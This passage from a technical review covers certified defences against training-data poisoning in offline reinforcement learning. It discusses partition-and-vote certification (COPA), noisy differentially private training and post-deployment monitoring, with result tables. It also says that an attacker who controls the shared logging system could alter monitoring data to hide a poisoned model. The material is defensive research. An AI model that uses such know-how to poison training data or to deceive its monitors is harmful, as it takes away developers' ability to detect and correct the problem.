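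The bounds so far describe how losses grow relative to an unknown optimal policy, and they leave constants unspecified. Certified training instead produces a number for a particular policy, such as how many trajectories an attacker would have to change to make the policy act differently in a given state.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, do this by dividing the data. Their method has four steps:

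1. Assign each trajectory to one of, say, 50 parts by a fixed calculation on its own contents. For the Atari games, they add up its pixel values.
2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, let the 50 policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.
4. Work out from the margin how many policies would have to change their votes to change the result.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part of the dataset, and so at most one vote. Suppose 30 policies vote to brake and 20 to continue. If an attacker changes four policies, the worst result is 26 to 24, and the car still brakes. A fifth change could produce a tie. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker chose the trajectories or what he wrote in them.

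Rewriting one trajectory can affect two policies, because its new contents may move it from one policy's training data to another's. The vote of 30 to 20 therefore withstands four added or removed trajectories, but only two rewritten ones. It would withstand four rewritten trajectories if the assignment depended on something the attacker could not change. For example, the developer could train one policy on the signed data from each of 50 robots. An attacker who took over a robot would then control one vote, however many false trajectories the robot supplied.

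The guarantee also applies to a batch that may already have been altered. If a developer suspects that an attacker added four of its trajectories, the developer knows that the policies would have chosen to brake without them too. The choice may still be bad, because the guarantee covers only whether the data changes could have reversed it.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and a driving simulation. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road, and in Breakout, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The table gives the average number of changes the vote could withstand at each step and compares the vote's reward with that of a single policy trained on all the data. All policies used a standard form of deep Q-learning.

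| Task | Certified changes, 30 policies | Certified changes, 50 policies | Reward, single policy | Reward, vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.9 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 1.1 | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway driving | 4.4 | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

Reward was slightly lower in Freeway, unchanged in the driving task and apparently much lower in Breakout, though the single policy's score there had a standard deviation of 117. In Freeway, moving forward is nearly always right, so the policies mostly agree. Breakout requires frequent changes of direction, and the figure may fall below its average of 2.1 when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

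The certified numbers are tiny compared with the datasets, which had 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout. With 50 policies, even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than about 25 changes. Using more policies raises this limit but leaves less data for each. For example, splitting 200 trajectories among 50 policies would give each policy only four.

Wu and colleagues also let the policies vote over several recent states together. With a window of four states, this slightly improved both the reward and the certified number in Freeway. In the driving task, it cut the reward from 29.1 to 13.4, probably because the car could no longer react quickly. A version that set the window size automatically took 79 seconds to play a Freeway episode with 50 policies, compared with 2.5 seconds for one ordinary policy.

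A guarantee about single actions doesn't directly bound the total reward. To bound the total, Wu and colleagues search every sequence of states that an altered policy could reach and take the lowest total reward. The search works only in an environment without randomness, and the number of sequences grows so quickly that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

### Certification by noisy training

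Liu and colleagues get a bound on total reward without this search. They borrow differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing much about any one person's data. Random noise added during training ensures that a few changed records can alter the probability of any outcome only slightly. For any set of policies, the probability of ending up with one of them satisfies

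Pr(altered data) ≤ e^η × Pr(original data) + δ

where η grows with the number of changed records and falls as the noise increases. If J is the average reward with the original data and b is the largest possible reward, then the average reward J′ with altered data satisfies

J′ ≥ e^(−η) × (J − bδ)

When δ is negligible, η = 0.1 guarantees 90% of the original reward and η = 0.69 guarantees half. The guarantee applies to the average reward over the random noise in training, so a single trained policy may do worse. Liu and colleagues mostly use a related form of differential privacy that gives tighter bounds.

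To certify single actions, they train 50 policies with different noise and count their votes. Liu and colleagues compared this with COPA's vote on the same two Atari games, using smaller datasets of 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. The certified sizes are the average number of altered trajectories that cannot change an action:

| Training | Freeway reward | Freeway certified size | Breakout reward | Breakout certified size |
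|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At similar reward, noisy training certified nearly six times as many trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. High noise reduced the reward by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With another learning algorithm, high noise reduced the Breakout reward from 389.3 to 102.7. The method also works for continuous actions, which COPA cannot handle. On the half-cheetah, the reward fell from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the noise.

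Liu and colleagues' headline comparison is for Freeway, where they certify that the reward falls by less than half if an attacker alters 7.17% of the trajectories, compared with 0.008% for COPA. That is a 900-fold gain in the percentage, but the percentages appear to refer to datasets of very different sizes. If so, 7.17% of 976 trajectories is about 70 and 0.008% of 121,892 is about 10, so the gain in the number of trajectories is roughly sevenfold.

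Another limitation of the reward guarantee for a batch learner is that it requires an estimate of J, which Liu and colleagues obtained by playing each game 500 times. Where test runs are impossible, estimating J from the batch would bring back the problems of off-policy evaluation. Certifying single actions requires only the policies' votes, not test runs.

Both sets of experiments used model-free learners. Partition and vote would work the same way with 50 transition models and a planner for each, but each model would have only a fiftieth of the data, so the planners would have more model errors to exploit. Noisy training suits model-based learning better in one respect, because any calculation that uses only the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the guarantee. A developer could therefore fit the transition model with noise and then plan in it for as long as necessary. This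 works only if the planner does not use the raw batch, and many planners start their rollouts from recorded states.

### Monitoring after deployment

If false records get through every earlier defence, the developer can still compare the model's predictions with what happens in the real environment. Hu and colleagues call this a late-stage defence, because the policy may do harm before anybody diagnoses the problem. The comparison also assumes that the sensors used for monitoring give accurate readings.

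Their results suggest that the comparison can be informative if the developer has a clean baseline. On the running dog task, the attack raised the model's average error by only 1.2 percentage points, but this increase would stand out because each run averaged about 5,000 transitions and the results varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. On the cube-stacking task, the increase was larger, but the results varied by more than a point between runs, so a single run would be harder to interpret.

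The model from before the latest update is a practical baseline. The developer can have both versions predict the same new transitions and go back to the old one if the new one does worse. A change in the environment would usually affect both models, so the comparison also avoids blaming the update for it. The comparison fails if the old model was already poisoned. Prediction error is only loosely related to reward, so the developer needs to watch returns as well.

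Monitoring data often travel through the same logging system as the data for the next update. An attacker who controls that system could alter the monitoring data to match the poisoned model's predictions. The monitor therefore needs its own copy of the sensor readings, taken before they reach the shared log.
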